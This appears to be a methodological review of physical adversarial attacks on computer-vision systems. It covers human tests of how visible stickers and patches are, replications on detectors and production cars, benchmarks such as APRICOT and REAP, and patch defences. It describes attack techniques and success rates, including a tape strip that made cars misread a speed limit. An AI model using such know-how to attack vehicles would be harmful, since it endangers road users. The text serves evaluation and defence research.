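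They call the changes imperceptible because of the pixel limit, and report no test with people. *AdvScene* found that limiting pixel changes barely affected the range of views in which an attack worked, but this doesn't show whether such a limit hides a print from people.

*IAP* (2025) tested visibility with people, but only on digital images. It showed 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds pairs of clean and altered images and asked which image was adversarial. They chose correctly in 4.2% of pairs for the new method and 94.5% for an earlier one. Participants could also answer that both images were clean, so the 4.2% can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two images. Requiring them to choose one image would be a stricter test, because people can often do better than chance even when they feel they are guessing.

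### Rating how natural an attack looks

*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on physical attacks, 20 of which claimed that their attacks were natural or stealthy. Such claims have become more common, appearing in 7 of 22 papers before 2020 and 13 of 26 from 2020 onwards. Eleven of the 20 papers ran no experiment to support the claim, and only five tested it with people. Those five used different methods. *MeshAdv*, for example, asked people to identify the object, which tests recognition.

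To compare attacks under the same conditions, Li and colleagues made 2,688 images of cars in CARLA. The images included five attacks, a plain car and a car with harmless painted pictures, with varied backgrounds, light, distances and camera angles. They recruited 126 people with an average age of 22 on a university campus. Each person viewed 320 images for 2.5 seconds apiece while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated each image from 1 to 5 on a dark screen.

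The most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77, well below the plain car's 3.93. Any unusual paintwork might lower the rating, so a fair test of whether an attack passes as decoration would compare it with the painted car. An ugly but ordinary car could also score badly, because participants judged whether the picture was "natural and beautiful", according to Li and colleagues' supplementary materials.

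People rated attacks as more natural from farther away and in brighter light, and ratings also varied with camera angle. Changing these conditions raised ratings by up to 34.73%, while the background had no significant effect. One attack's rating rose by 8.09% when the picture used to disguise it was changed from a bird to a cat. People gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the car, but this doesn't show that drawing less attention would make a pattern look more natural.

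Viewing conditions can change which attack looks more natural. People rated the UPC attack more natural than AdvCam overall, but they rated AdvCam higher at 10 metres and from some directions. Researchers who show people only one view can therefore choose one that favours their own attack. Li and colleagues propose a shorter test with ten views per attack to reduce this problem.

Individual ratings were noisy. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between raters, agreement was 0.22 at first and 0.34 after the researchers removed ratings that fitted poorly with the rest, which raises agreement almost automatically. If 0.34 describes single ratings, the average of ten ratings would have a reliability of about 0.84, so the averages are much more trustworthy than any one person's score.

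Li and colleagues also trained a neural network, DPA, to predict the ratings. It estimates the probability of each rating from 1 to 5, then averages the ratings weighted by those probabilities. Training also encourages it to rely on the parts of the image that people looked at. The table shows how closely four automatic scores matched people's ranking of the images, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. LPIPS compares images using features from a neural network, and ResNet50 is an ordinary image network trained on the same ratings as DPA.

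| Score | Simulated images | Simulated attacks left out of training | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| LPIPS | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| ResNet50 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| DPA | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.43 |

The second column of results is the relevant one for a new attack, because DPA will not have been trained on that attack. On the 504 real photographs, which showed a toy car with paper patterns stuck to it, even DPA's score accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in people's rankings. The score could help a designer discard the worst patterns, but it can't support a claim about how people would judge a printed pattern.

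### Graffiti and drivers' suspicions

Eykholt and colleagues made a different case for their road-sign stickers, which resemble the vandalism that drivers already see on signs. Fortune's *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017) reported that the alterations look like graffiti or general wear. They assumed that people would see the stickers but not suspect an attack. This is plausible, but the stickers' success at fooling classifiers isn't evidence for it, and Li and colleagues list no test of naturalness for this attack.

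In *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023) showed 100 American car owners a clean stop sign, a stop sign altered with the *ShapeShifter* attack, and a road with and without an adversarial patch that looks like dirt. They didn't mention that anyone had tampered with the images. Participants agreed less strongly that the altered sign was a stop sign and that the road with the patch had clear lane lines, so they noticed a difference. The participants then watched a simulated car fail because of one of the attacks, and on average they did not believe that an attack was the cause.

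That supports the assumption that people can see an attack without recognising it as one. But the altered sign didn't carry the stickers from the 2017 study, and the survey included no sign with ordinary graffiti. The survey also prompted participants to rate the possibility of an intentional attack, which probably made them more suspicious than they would have been on the road.

The *Avara* experiment did include an ordinary dirty sign. Drivers rated its abnormality at 2.28 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for the adversarial signs, and their gaze rested longer on the adversarial ones. This seems to count against the graffiti argument, but the simulated car stopped at the dirty sign and drove past the adversarial one. Because drivers rated the signs afterwards and could watch a replay, the car's mistake may have made the adversarial sign seem stranger. The adversarial sign also always came last.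 Repeating the test with the signs in random order and a car that stops at all of them would separate these effects from the effect of the sign's appearance.

After a short lesson on adversarial signs, the share of drivers who took control of the car at the adversarial sign rose from 42% to 64%. Some of the increase may have come from practice, because the drivers had already seen the car fail at the same junction. Even after the lesson, one driver noticed a shadow on the sign and thought it was normal.

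*FlyTrap* (2025), an attack on drones that follow people, used umbrellas with adversarial patterns. Its survey asked 200 people in the United States to judge one of these umbrellas alongside eight from shops. Only 5.9% found the adversarial umbrella suspicious, while 26.7% said none was, so roughly two-thirds suspected at least one ordinary umbrella. Asking which object is suspicious apparently leads people to name one, so a rate for the adversarial object means little without the rates for ordinary ones.

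### Designing a study with people

Researchers can test whether an alteration is invisible by asking people to look for changes, since an alteration that informed viewers can't find is very unlikely to attract a passing driver's attention. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed guidelines for such tests on digital images. Participants first take a colour-vision test and practise spotting edited pictures. They then rate 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), along with six images included to check whether they are paying attention.

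The colour-vision and attention checks matter. In the first experiment, 17 of the 128 people invited failed the colour-vision test, even though the recruitment service had already screened out people who reported colour blindness. Real images averaged only 0.92, so people who expect edits also doubt real images. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks with 346 participants in total, and none of the attacks was imperceptible.

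A non-significant difference wouldn't prove that people can't see an attack, so the study uses an equivalence test. This test sets the largest acceptable difference in advance (here 0.2 points) and checks whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction.

A test of whether people find a sign suspicious must not give them practice in spotting edits. The tester can describe it as a study of road scenes, show each person only one of the test signs among ordinary scenes, and explain the real purpose afterwards. The comparison signs should include a worn sign and a sign with ordinary stickers that match the adversarial stickers in size, colour and position. Questions should go from open to specific, starting with what the person remembers, then what the sign was, whether anything looked unusual, and what might have caused it. Any question that mentions attacks should come last.

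The viewing time and the size of the image should match what a driver would see on the road. A car at 50 km/h takes about 2.9 seconds to go from 50 to 10 metres from a sign. A sign 0.75 metres wide and 30 metres away should be 1.75 centimetres wide on a screen 70 centimetres from the viewer. Filling the screen with the sign would make the stickers far too easy to see.

Suppose 100 people see each of four signs, and someone who doesn't know which sign each person saw sorts their answers.

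| Sign | Noticed something unusual | Suspected an attempt to fool a car |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 0% |
| Worn | 30% | 1% |
| Ordinary stickers | 62% | 5% |
| Adversarial stickers | 70% | 8% |

The hit rate for noticing the adversarial sign is 70%. The false-alarm rate is 4% for the clean sign and 62% for a sign with ordinary stickers. A standard measure of how well people tell two things apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts each rate to a position on the normal curve. Here d′ is about 2.3 against the clean sign and 0.2 against ordinary stickers, so people can easily see that the sign has something on it but can barely tell the adversarial stickers from ordinary ones.

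The rates of suspicion differ by 3 points, but with 100 people per sign, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +10 points. The tester therefore can't conclude that the adversarial stickers are no more suspicious than ordinary ones. If both true rates were about 6.5%, an equivalence test would need about 420 people per sign to have an 80% chance of showing that they differ by less than 5 points.

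*Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*, a review, describes experiments in which drivers didn't know that objects such as a small carton or a car muffler lay beside the road. They detected the objects earlier by day than at night, and detection distance varied widely between drivers. A closed-track test of an adversarial sign would therefore need many drivers, both day and night sessions, and a stated reason for the drive that doesn't mention signs.

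## Repeating published attacks on new models, cameras and cars

When a published attack fails when a tester repeats it, the attack may be weak, the tester may have built it wrongly, or the original claim may not have covered the tester's model or car. Which explanation is most likely depends on how closely the tester followed the original study.

| Kind of repetition | What the tester uses | Likeliest meaning of a failure |
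|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The authors' own pattern, code, images and model | The attack is weaker than published, or the scoring differs |
| Replication | New code and new prints, made from the paper's description | The paper leaves out a detail that matters |
| Extension | A working attack on a new model, camera or product | The original claim didn't cover the new case |

Papers use these words loosely, and many repetitions mix the three. If a tester rebuilds an attack from its description, tries it only on a new car and sees it fail, the tester can't tell whether the description left out a detail or the paper never claimed the attack would work on other cars.

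### The stop signs of 2017

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu and colleagues ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on photographs and videos of the stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues had altered with stickers and posters. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph reproduced from the original paper. In the original team's videos, the detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates for the videos because they thought the effect was too strong to need significance testing.

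Lu and colleagues made no new prints or recordings. The original team sent them full-resolution videos on request, so only the model changed. The stickers had been made for classifiers that received the sign already cropped and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, so the new result didn't show that the original one was wrong. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a printed object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

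Two months later, three of the same researchers showed one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made three altered stop signs to fool Faster R-CNN, printed them and drove past them. The table gives miss rates calculated from their counts. The detector found the clean sign in every frame of the digital test.

| Altered sign | Missed when pasted | Missed when printed | Real sign nearby missed |
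|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | 99% | 35% | 42% |
| Sign 2 | 91% | 57% | 52% |
| Sign 3, with a much stronger alteration | 98% | 63% | 26% |

Only the third sign clearly worked in print, and mostly in front of trees. There, the detector missed the altered sign in 83% of frames and the real one in 8%. Against the sky, it missed the altered sign in 51% and the real one in 38%. The real sign was probably harder to detect because it was smaller, at 20 inches across compared with 30, so the comparison may understate the effect of all three attacks. The pasted rates are inflated because more than half of those frames came from videos that the researchers had used to make the patterns.

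The team that made the original stickers replied in 2018 with *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their first patterns failed whenever the sign moved from its original position in the image, so they optimised over random positions and rotations, and tried to lower the highest stop-sign score in any candidate box. They made the new patterns for YOLOv2 and also ran Faster R-CNN on the videos to test transfer. They measured success as the share of frames in which each detector missed the sign.

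| Detector | Poster, indoors | Stickers, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 58.9% | 40.2% | 18.9% |

The paper gives no miss rates for a clean sign, so some of these misses may have happened without the attack. This matters most for Faster R-CNN, which ran at a default confidence threshold of 80% and would have discarded many weak but correct detections. Even so, the two later papers showed that printed signs could fool detectors, although the stickers from 2017 did not.

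### Rebuilding an attack from a paper and its code

Published attacks are often hard to replicate, even when the code is available. In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried to rebuild the white-box version of *GRAPHITE*, an attack on road-sign classifiers. They report in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* that the *GRAPHITE* paper left out several settings, including the number of iterations and the step size, which they could find only in the code. They also had to fix technical problems in that code. Their version produced images that differed from the original program's by an average of about 3 levels out of 255.

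They measured success as the share of randomly transformed images on which the attack worked.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Published result | 77.53% |
| Rebuilt, with the original transformations | 75.37% |
| Rebuilt, with no transformations | 68.44% |
| Rebuilt, with different transformations | 54.97% |

The rebuilt attack came within about 2 percentage points of the published rate, so the replication succeeded. The rate fell 20 points with different transformations, a failed extension that Hamon and Junklewitz take as a sign that the attack may be fitted too closely to its default set. The paper doesn't say clearly whether they used the new transformations to make the patches or only to score them. If they only scored the original patches, the result shows that those patches work under a narrow range of changes, but if they made new ones, it shows that the method depends on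 a good choice of transformations.

In a separate digital test, success was 70% with only slight blur and noise. It fell to between 7% and 18% when the researchers combined a small rotation and colour shift of the patch with changes in perspective, brightness and saturation. They also printed a patch on ordinary A4 paper and stuck it to a European stop sign in a laboratory. Lighting had little effect on the result, but a small change in camera angle could change it. They give no counts for the printed test, so its results can't be compared with the digital rates.

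Hamon and Junklewitz report that they could not reliably produce robust printed patches in the time they had, and conclude that this difficulty should lower estimates of the threat. Their result is reasonable evidence about the effort needed in 2023, but weaker evidence about attackers with more time, who need only one working patch, or about later attacks with better code.

In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) optimised a patch to suppress every detection in an image, always placing it at the centre. It had a success rate of 95% there, but moving it by as little as one pixel cut this to around 18%. A replication could therefore fail just because it rounded the position differently. Patches optimised at random positions reached about 72%, but the first prints still failed to push any object's confidence below the threshold of 0.5. The researchers had not yet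 included changes in colour, rotation or size.

In the same study, ten optimisation runs that differed only in their random seed gave success rates up to 3.75 points apart. A 2-point difference between a replication and the original, as with *GRAPHITE*, is therefore unremarkable. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from one digital attack and printed attacks probably vary more.

Software libraries make old attacks easier to run, but their default settings may not match the original study. Biton and colleagues used DPatch and Robust DPatch from a public library, and their printed patches barely lowered the detectors' confidence. They chose YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN because the attacks had been designed for those detectors. However, they ran Robust DPatch on Faster R-CNN, while the original printed tests used YOLOv3, according to Pavlitskaya and colleagues. The weak result could therefore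 come from the attack, the default settings or the change of detector.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

The largest repetition on production cars is by Wang and colleagues, who presented it in February 2025. They chose the three hiding attacks on traffic signs that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (the 2018 attack on YOLOv2), SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*) and FTE (by Jia and colleagues). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers and consulted the original authors. They then checked them on the original models at the original distances.

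| Attack | Published success | Rebuilt success | Published transfer to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 18.9% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 46.1% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.8% |

This check is the study's main strength because it makes it less likely that later failures came from a badly built attack. The SIB result matches the published one poorly, but the attack did better in the reproduction. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to optimisation settings and to the photographs used to make the patterns robust. The match for FTE depends on keeping the original test conditions. When the same team later measured the attack from 0 to 30 metres, its average success on the same type of detector was only 47.5%. They don't explain the difference, but much of it is probably due to the choice of distances.

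For the cars, the team made new patterns using two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and a recent version of Faster R-CNN. They tested the patterns against four car models from 2023 and 2024 on the roof of a car park. The tests took place on sunny afternoons, in light of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each run started about 50 metres from the sign, and the car approached at 5 mph (8 km/h), the site's speed limit. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

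Not every car recognised both stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, so there were five pairings of car and sign. The team tested three attacks with two surrogate models on each pairing, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. In all 15 runs with clean signs, the cars displayed the sign.

| Sign and car | Combinations | Hidden in all three runs | Hidden in no runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, car 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
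| Stop sign, car 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Speed limit, cars 2, 3 and 4 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 30 | 2 | 28 |

The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for the published transfer rates, but the two figures measure different things. The 51.6% is based mostly on research models' outputs on video frames, while the 6.67% is based on what a car displayed over a whole approach. The average also depends on which published results are included. For RP2, Wang and colleagues used the 18.9% rate for stickers outdoors, but the paper that reported it also gave a rate of 40.2% for a poster outdoors.

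On car 2, two of the six patterns hid the stop sign every time, so it would be too strong to conclude that the attacks fail. The two were RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5. Neither attack worked when made on the other model, so a test with a single surrogate would have missed one of the successes. RP2 also had the lowest published transfer rate of the three attacks. Each of the 28 failures is based on only three runs.

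FTE fooled an unidentified production car in its original paper but none of these four. These failures show that one success on one car was a poor basis for a claim about cars in general, but they don't refute the earlier result. The cars were different, and details of the rebuilt pattern may have been too. The surrogate model is a less likely explanation for the different outcomes, because the original pattern was also made on YOLOv5.

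The results also don't show that cars are safe from attack. The team tested only hiding attacks, and a car that remembers signs resists those but is more vulnerable to false signs. An attacker could also keep trying patterns on one car model until one worked. The slow approach probably helped the cars as well. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has many more chances to detect a hidden sign at the lower speed.

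Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands and listed a fifth to hide which four they used. If the untested brand is Toyota, the largest of the five, the share falls to about 19%. Both figures are correct only if all of a brand's models use the same system.

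### A strip of tape and a newer camera

An earlier test on production cars shows why a tester should try simplifying an attack that works. The security company McAfee first repeated published attacks on stop-sign classifiers, then made stickers that caused its own webcam-based classifier to misread speed-limit signs. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports that two 2016 Teslas, which used a camera system from the supplier Mobileye, read a 35 mph sign with the stickers on it as 85 mph.

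The researchers then removed the stickers one by one, and the misreading continued. Eventually, a single strip of black tape about 2 inches long, extending the middle bar of the 3, was enough to cause it. This suggests that the camera simply confused a slightly altered 3 with an 8. The test revealed a real flaw, but it is weak evidence that patterns optimised on one model transfer to a car.

The misreading also affected the car's speed. With one version of the cruise control, double-tapping the lever set the speed to the limit the car had read, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The tester braked well before it reached that speed. Beene (2020) reports in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* that the effect depended on a particular sequence of turning on the driver-assistance function and encountering the altered sign.

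McAfee later tried the attack on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera system, which did not appear to be susceptible. The company described this testing as very limited, and the result applies only to the tested alterations on that version of the system. Mobileye had said that its more recent versions dealt with such cases, so a deliberate fix is plausible, but other changes in the camera or software could also explain the result. The newest Teslas at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read traffic signs, so McAfee could not use them for comparison.

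### Old methods on newer detectors

A tester can try an old attack on a newer detector by showing it the original pattern, which tests transfer, or by using the original method to make a new pattern for that detector. The original pattern may fail even when the method still works.

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, used a 2019 method for hiding people to make 280 patches, ten for each of 28 newer detectors. They then tested every patch on every detector, using edited images. The old method still lowered the scores of many of the newer detectors, though not equally. Patches made on larger models usually transferred better, and the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models resisted patches from other detector families best.

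Their results also show that a patch does not always work best on the model it was made for. Patches made on most other model families hurt the YOLO-NAS detectors' performance more than patches made on YOLO-NAS itself. A tester who tried the old method only on YOLO-NAS and got a weak patch might wrongly conclude that the detector was robust.

The study included plain grey and random-noise patches as controls. All the detectors were sensitive to one medium shade of grey, possibly because training software often uses that shade to fill empty parts of an image. A blank control patch may therefore affect a new model too, and testing several shades would show whether it does.

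Repeated tests of a published attack need extra care when the researchers have a rival method. *DePatch* (2024) reports that an earlier clothing pattern, AdvTexture, lost nearly all its effect on detectors other than the one it was made for, while the paper's own pattern transferred much better within each family of detectors. The result may well be right, but researchers usually put more effort into tuning their own method than a competitor's. Cao and colleagues reduced one source of unfairness by filming competitors' patches with the same phone and from the same moving car as their own. This makes the recordings comparable, but the competitors' patches may still be weaker than the originals.

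Research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, has similar problems. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, blame poor reproducibility on unshared code, inconsistent set-ups and differences in hardware. They published open code that other researchers can use to check digital results by repeating such attacks on recorded data and in simulation. They also 3D-printed one object and showed that it worked on a real sensor, but this was a small demonstration. They left physical tests out of their formal protocol because of the cost, the complexity and the lack of standard set-ups.

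### Recovering the original result first

A tester should first try to reproduce the published figure with the original pattern, images, model and scoring rule, after deciding how close the result must be to count as a match. If they have to remake the pattern, they should use several optimisation seeds. If the files haven't been released, it is worth asking the authors for them, as the 2017 detector test showed. The tester should start changing components, one at a time, only after this initial test.

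Here is an invented example for a hiding attack with a published attack gain of 70 percentage points.

| Step | Change from the previous step | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (authors' pattern, images and model) | 69 points |
| 2 | New print, with the original type of camera and distances | 61 points |
| 3 | The tester's own camera | 57 points |
| 4 | A newer detector, run on the recordings from step 3 | 8 points |
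| 5 | A new pattern, made on the newer detector with the same method | 52 points |

The old pattern doesn't transfer to the newer detector, but the method still works on it. A tester who started at step 4 would have seen only the 8 points and could have blamed the print, the camera or the original paper. Step 4 needs no new photographs, so only the detector can explain the fall. Step 5 needs a new print, which the tester should photograph in the same session as the old print and a control patch.

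If step 1 fails, the tester should check the software versions, image size and thresholds before doubting the attack. If the original model no longer exists, the tester can use the closest available version as the baseline but should report the substitution, because the different model could also cause a poor match.

A production car is harder to test because the tester can see only what the car displays or does. The tester can record each approach with a separate camera behind the windscreen and run the surrogate model on the recording. If the surrogate misses the sign but the car displays it, the print worked under that day's conditions but the attack didn't transfer to the car. If both detect the sign, the failure may be due to the print, the light or the distance, and the tester learns little about the car.

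The tester should also record the car's model, year and software version. Wang and colleagues told all four manufacturers about their results, and McAfee contacted Tesla and Mobileye before publishing, so the companies had a chance to change their products. If RP2 failed on car 2 today, a software update could be the reason. Outsiders can't easily check, because the published paper doesn't identify car 2's model.

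## Shared benchmarks and what a test report should contain

A shared benchmark gives every laboratory the same scenes, attacks, victim models and scoring rule, so none of these can explain a difference between two laboratories' results. It doesn't cover the tester's own printer, camera or site, so it can help someone choose between two detectors but can't show whether a particular printed attack will work at a particular junction.

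Three patch benchmarks use different kinds of images. *APRICOT* consists of photographs of printed patches. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) uses real street photographs with patches pasted onto the road signs, their angle and brightness matched to the scene. *PADetBench* (Lian and colleagues) uses only scenes simulated in CARLA.

| Benchmark | Images | What a user can change |
|---|---|---|
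| *APRICOT* | 1,011 phone photographs | The model or defence |
| *REAP* | 8,433 street photographs with 14,651 signs | The pattern, its size and the model |
| *PADetBench* | 7,200 simulated images per attack | The pattern, view, weather and model |

### Printed patches in public places

A team at MITRE, a US research organisation, made *APRICOT* to test appearing attacks outside the laboratory. They designed 60 patches, one round and one square for each combination of three detectors and ten objects, such as an apple or a suitcase. They printed each patch 10 inches (25 cm) wide on matt card. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers each took three patches to at least five public places and photographed them from varied distances and angles.

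Nobody measured the patch angles when the photographs were taken, so annotators estimated them later by eye. Only 1.5% of the photographs show a patch at more than 45 degrees, too few to test steep angles. A false detection counts as a success for the attack only if its box is at most twice the size of the patch's box. Without this rule, a correctly detected bench with a patch lying on it could count as a success.

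The table shows how often each patch made its own victim model report the intended object.

| Victim model | Pasted, all sizes | Printed, all sizes | Pasted, under 10% of image | Printed, under 10% of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

The photographs show how the printed patches did in ordinary use, but they can't measure the digital-to-physical gap because the printed patches typically filled about 2% of the image, while the pasted ones filled 5% to 25%. This difference in size may explain part of why the patches seem to have lost most of their effect when printed. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, the gap shrinks to a few points for two detectors and reverses for Faster R-CNN. Even these groups aren't well matched, because no pasted patch filled less than 5%.

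Patches caused at least one false detection of any class in 17% to 38% of the photographs, depending on the detector. The detectors often reported square patches as televisions, books or kites, so shape and bright colours may have caused some of the false detections. The set has no photographs of ordinary coloured cards, which would have shown how many.

### Patches pasted onto real road signs

To place a patch at the right angle, Hingun and colleagues start from the outline of each sign, which the source dataset supplies. Their software fills in any dents in the outline, fits an ellipse or a polygon to it, and checks the shape against a classifier's label for the sign. It then picks four reference points, such as four corners of an octagon or the ends of an ellipse's two axes. These points determine the perspective transform, which moves a point (x, y) on a flat drawing of the sign to

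x′ = (ax + by + c) ÷ (gx + hy + 1), y′ = (dx + ey + f) ÷ (gx + hy + 1)

in the photograph. There are eight unknown numbers, a to h, and each reference point gives two equations, so four points are enough. A triangular sign has only three corners, so its transform leaves out g and h. It can stretch and slant the patch but can't make the far side smaller. The researchers inspected every sign and corrected errors by hand.

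The lighting transform changes each pixel value P of the patch to αP + β. Suppose 20% of pixel values on a shaded sign are below 0.10 and 20% are above 0.50, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The software sets β to 0.10 and α to the difference, 0.40, so black in the patch becomes 0.10 and white becomes 0.50. Because the same α and β apply to the whole sign and to all three colour channels, the transform can't reproduce a shadow across half the sign or the orange tint of evening light.

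The researchers checked both transforms against photographs of 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a patch. They rendered the patch onto each photograph of the bare sign and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. The perspective transform had an average corner error of 1.13, compared with 1.72 for just moving and resizing the patch. The average colour error was 0.11, or about 28 levels out of 255 if the colour scale runs from 0 to 1.

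This check covers position and colour, but not whether a detector fails on the same images. Running the detectors on all 44 matched pairs would have tested that, much as the validation of *AdvScene* did. Such a test matters because the lighting transform affected the results more than the geometric one. Removing the lighting transform raised attack success by 23 points against YOLOF and 14 points against Faster R-CNN. Tests that paste patches at full brightness probably overstate success, as Hingun and colleagues argue, but if their own patches are too dull, their benchmark understates it.

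The next table gives the share of signs that three detectors missed or misread.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| One, 10 by 10 inches | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| One, 10 by 20 inches | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two, each 10 by 20 inches | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs are less effective than earlier work suggested. That is fair for the smallest patch, which added 11 to 18 points. But the two large panels, close in size to those in earlier stop-sign attacks, added 46 to 54 points. The main results include no blank panels, so covering the sign could account for some of that rise.

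Simpler digital tests predicted these results poorly. On REAP-S, a version of the benchmark that groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size, the smallest patch succeeded on 28% to 39% of the real signs that the detectors had found without a patch. On artificial signs pasted into street scenes, it succeeded on 57% to 89%. The types of sign also ranked differently in the two tests, so subtracting a fixed amount from the results on artificial signs wouldn't correct them.

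### Simulated scenes and 48 detectors

For each attack, Lian and colleagues rendered every combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, two vertical angles, eight horizontal angles, five distances and three locations. The later version of the benchmark covers 48 detectors and 23 attacks on vehicles, people and road signs.

Attacks on vehicles lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, compared with less than 20% for attacks on people. Lian and colleagues suggest that designers of vehicle patterns usually account for three dimensions, whereas most patterns for people are flat patches that work only in certain conditions. Some newer detectors, including the YOLO series, resisted most of the attacks, but high accuracy on clean images didn't reliably mean high resistance.

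A low score here doesn't always mean an attack is weak at its original task. Lian and colleagues included some patterns made for aerial images and others made for models that estimate distance, to see whether they would transfer.

### Comparing defences

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, from August 2025, tested 11 defences using 94 patches and 94,000 edited images. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 31%. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, each raised it to about 76%. Their worst results differed more, at 56% for NutNet, 47% for NAPGuard and 41% for PAD. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car.

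NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A test of a defence should therefore measure detection of the attacked object as well as detection of the patch.

The researchers also report that defences do poorly against natural-looking patches because the defences raise average precision only slightly, but these patches were weak even without a defence. Before any defence, average precision was 73% with a natural-looking patch called GNAP and 34% with AdvPatch. The PAD defence raised these figures to 83% and 68%, so people with the natural-looking patch were still easier to detect.

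This benchmark includes a small test with printed patches and an iPhone, but the researchers leave attacks printed on clothes or cars to future work. They also tested adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence, and these got past several defences that had done well against ordinary patches.

### How benchmarks age

A benchmark with fixed attacks will eventually test them on models newer than the attacks. Lian and colleagues found that attacks did worse in their benchmark than in the original papers, and suggest that both newer detectors and more demanding conditions contributed. Testing the attacks on the original victim models in the same simulated scenes would separate the two causes. Low scores for old patterns don't show that new detectors are safe, because the old methods may still produce new patterns that work on them, as Bayer and colleagues found.

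Designers also tune their methods to a benchmark. *APRICOT* reserves six patches for development and 54 for testing, with different photographers for each group. The defence in *PAD* (2024) cut the attack success rate on these photographs to 2.27% without training on any patches. The defence in *Segment and Complete*, which according to *PAD* trained on APRICOT data, reached 2.17%. The difference is about one photograph, so this test can no longer distinguish the two defences.

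A defence can also score well by learning too simple a cue. The MITRE team trained one model to find adversarial patches and another to find patches of random noise. On their photographs, the two had almost the same average precision, 0.94, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Apparently the models only needed to spot bright, busy shapes to score this well. A defence that relies on this cue could fail on a pattern that looks like ordinary graffiti.

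Hingun and colleagues trained a DINO detector on attacked images. It missed or misread 9.4% of plain signs but only 1.8% of signs with the smallest patch. They suspect it had overfitted to some patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence that a sign is there.

A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Until August 2023, "REAP" meant the 11-class set now called REAP-S. The revised paper's text still reports that the smallest patch raises the rate of missed signs on REAP-S by 8 to 12 points, but its table shows 23 to 32. Anyone quoting a score should give the benchmark's version. A laboratory can keep an old test for comparison and add patches made for the current model, leaving some of them unused until the design is final.

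### Official test protocols

No official body appears to have a settled public protocol for testing printed patches. The closest equivalents are test software and programmes still in progress.

GARD, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, produced the MITRE photographs and a software testbed called Armory. Armory runs a model on clean data, on attacked data, and again with a defence in place. Armory makes digital tests repeatable but leaves printing and photography to the user. According to Xu and colleagues, even GARD's seventh evaluation scored only patches that software had inserted into simulated scenes.

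GARD has ended, and its developers archived the original Armory in 2024, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*. A successor library continues the digital tests. Its funders include JATIC, a testing programme of the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO). CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) limits JATIC to testing models and lists a lack of tools for realistic operating conditions as a key problem.

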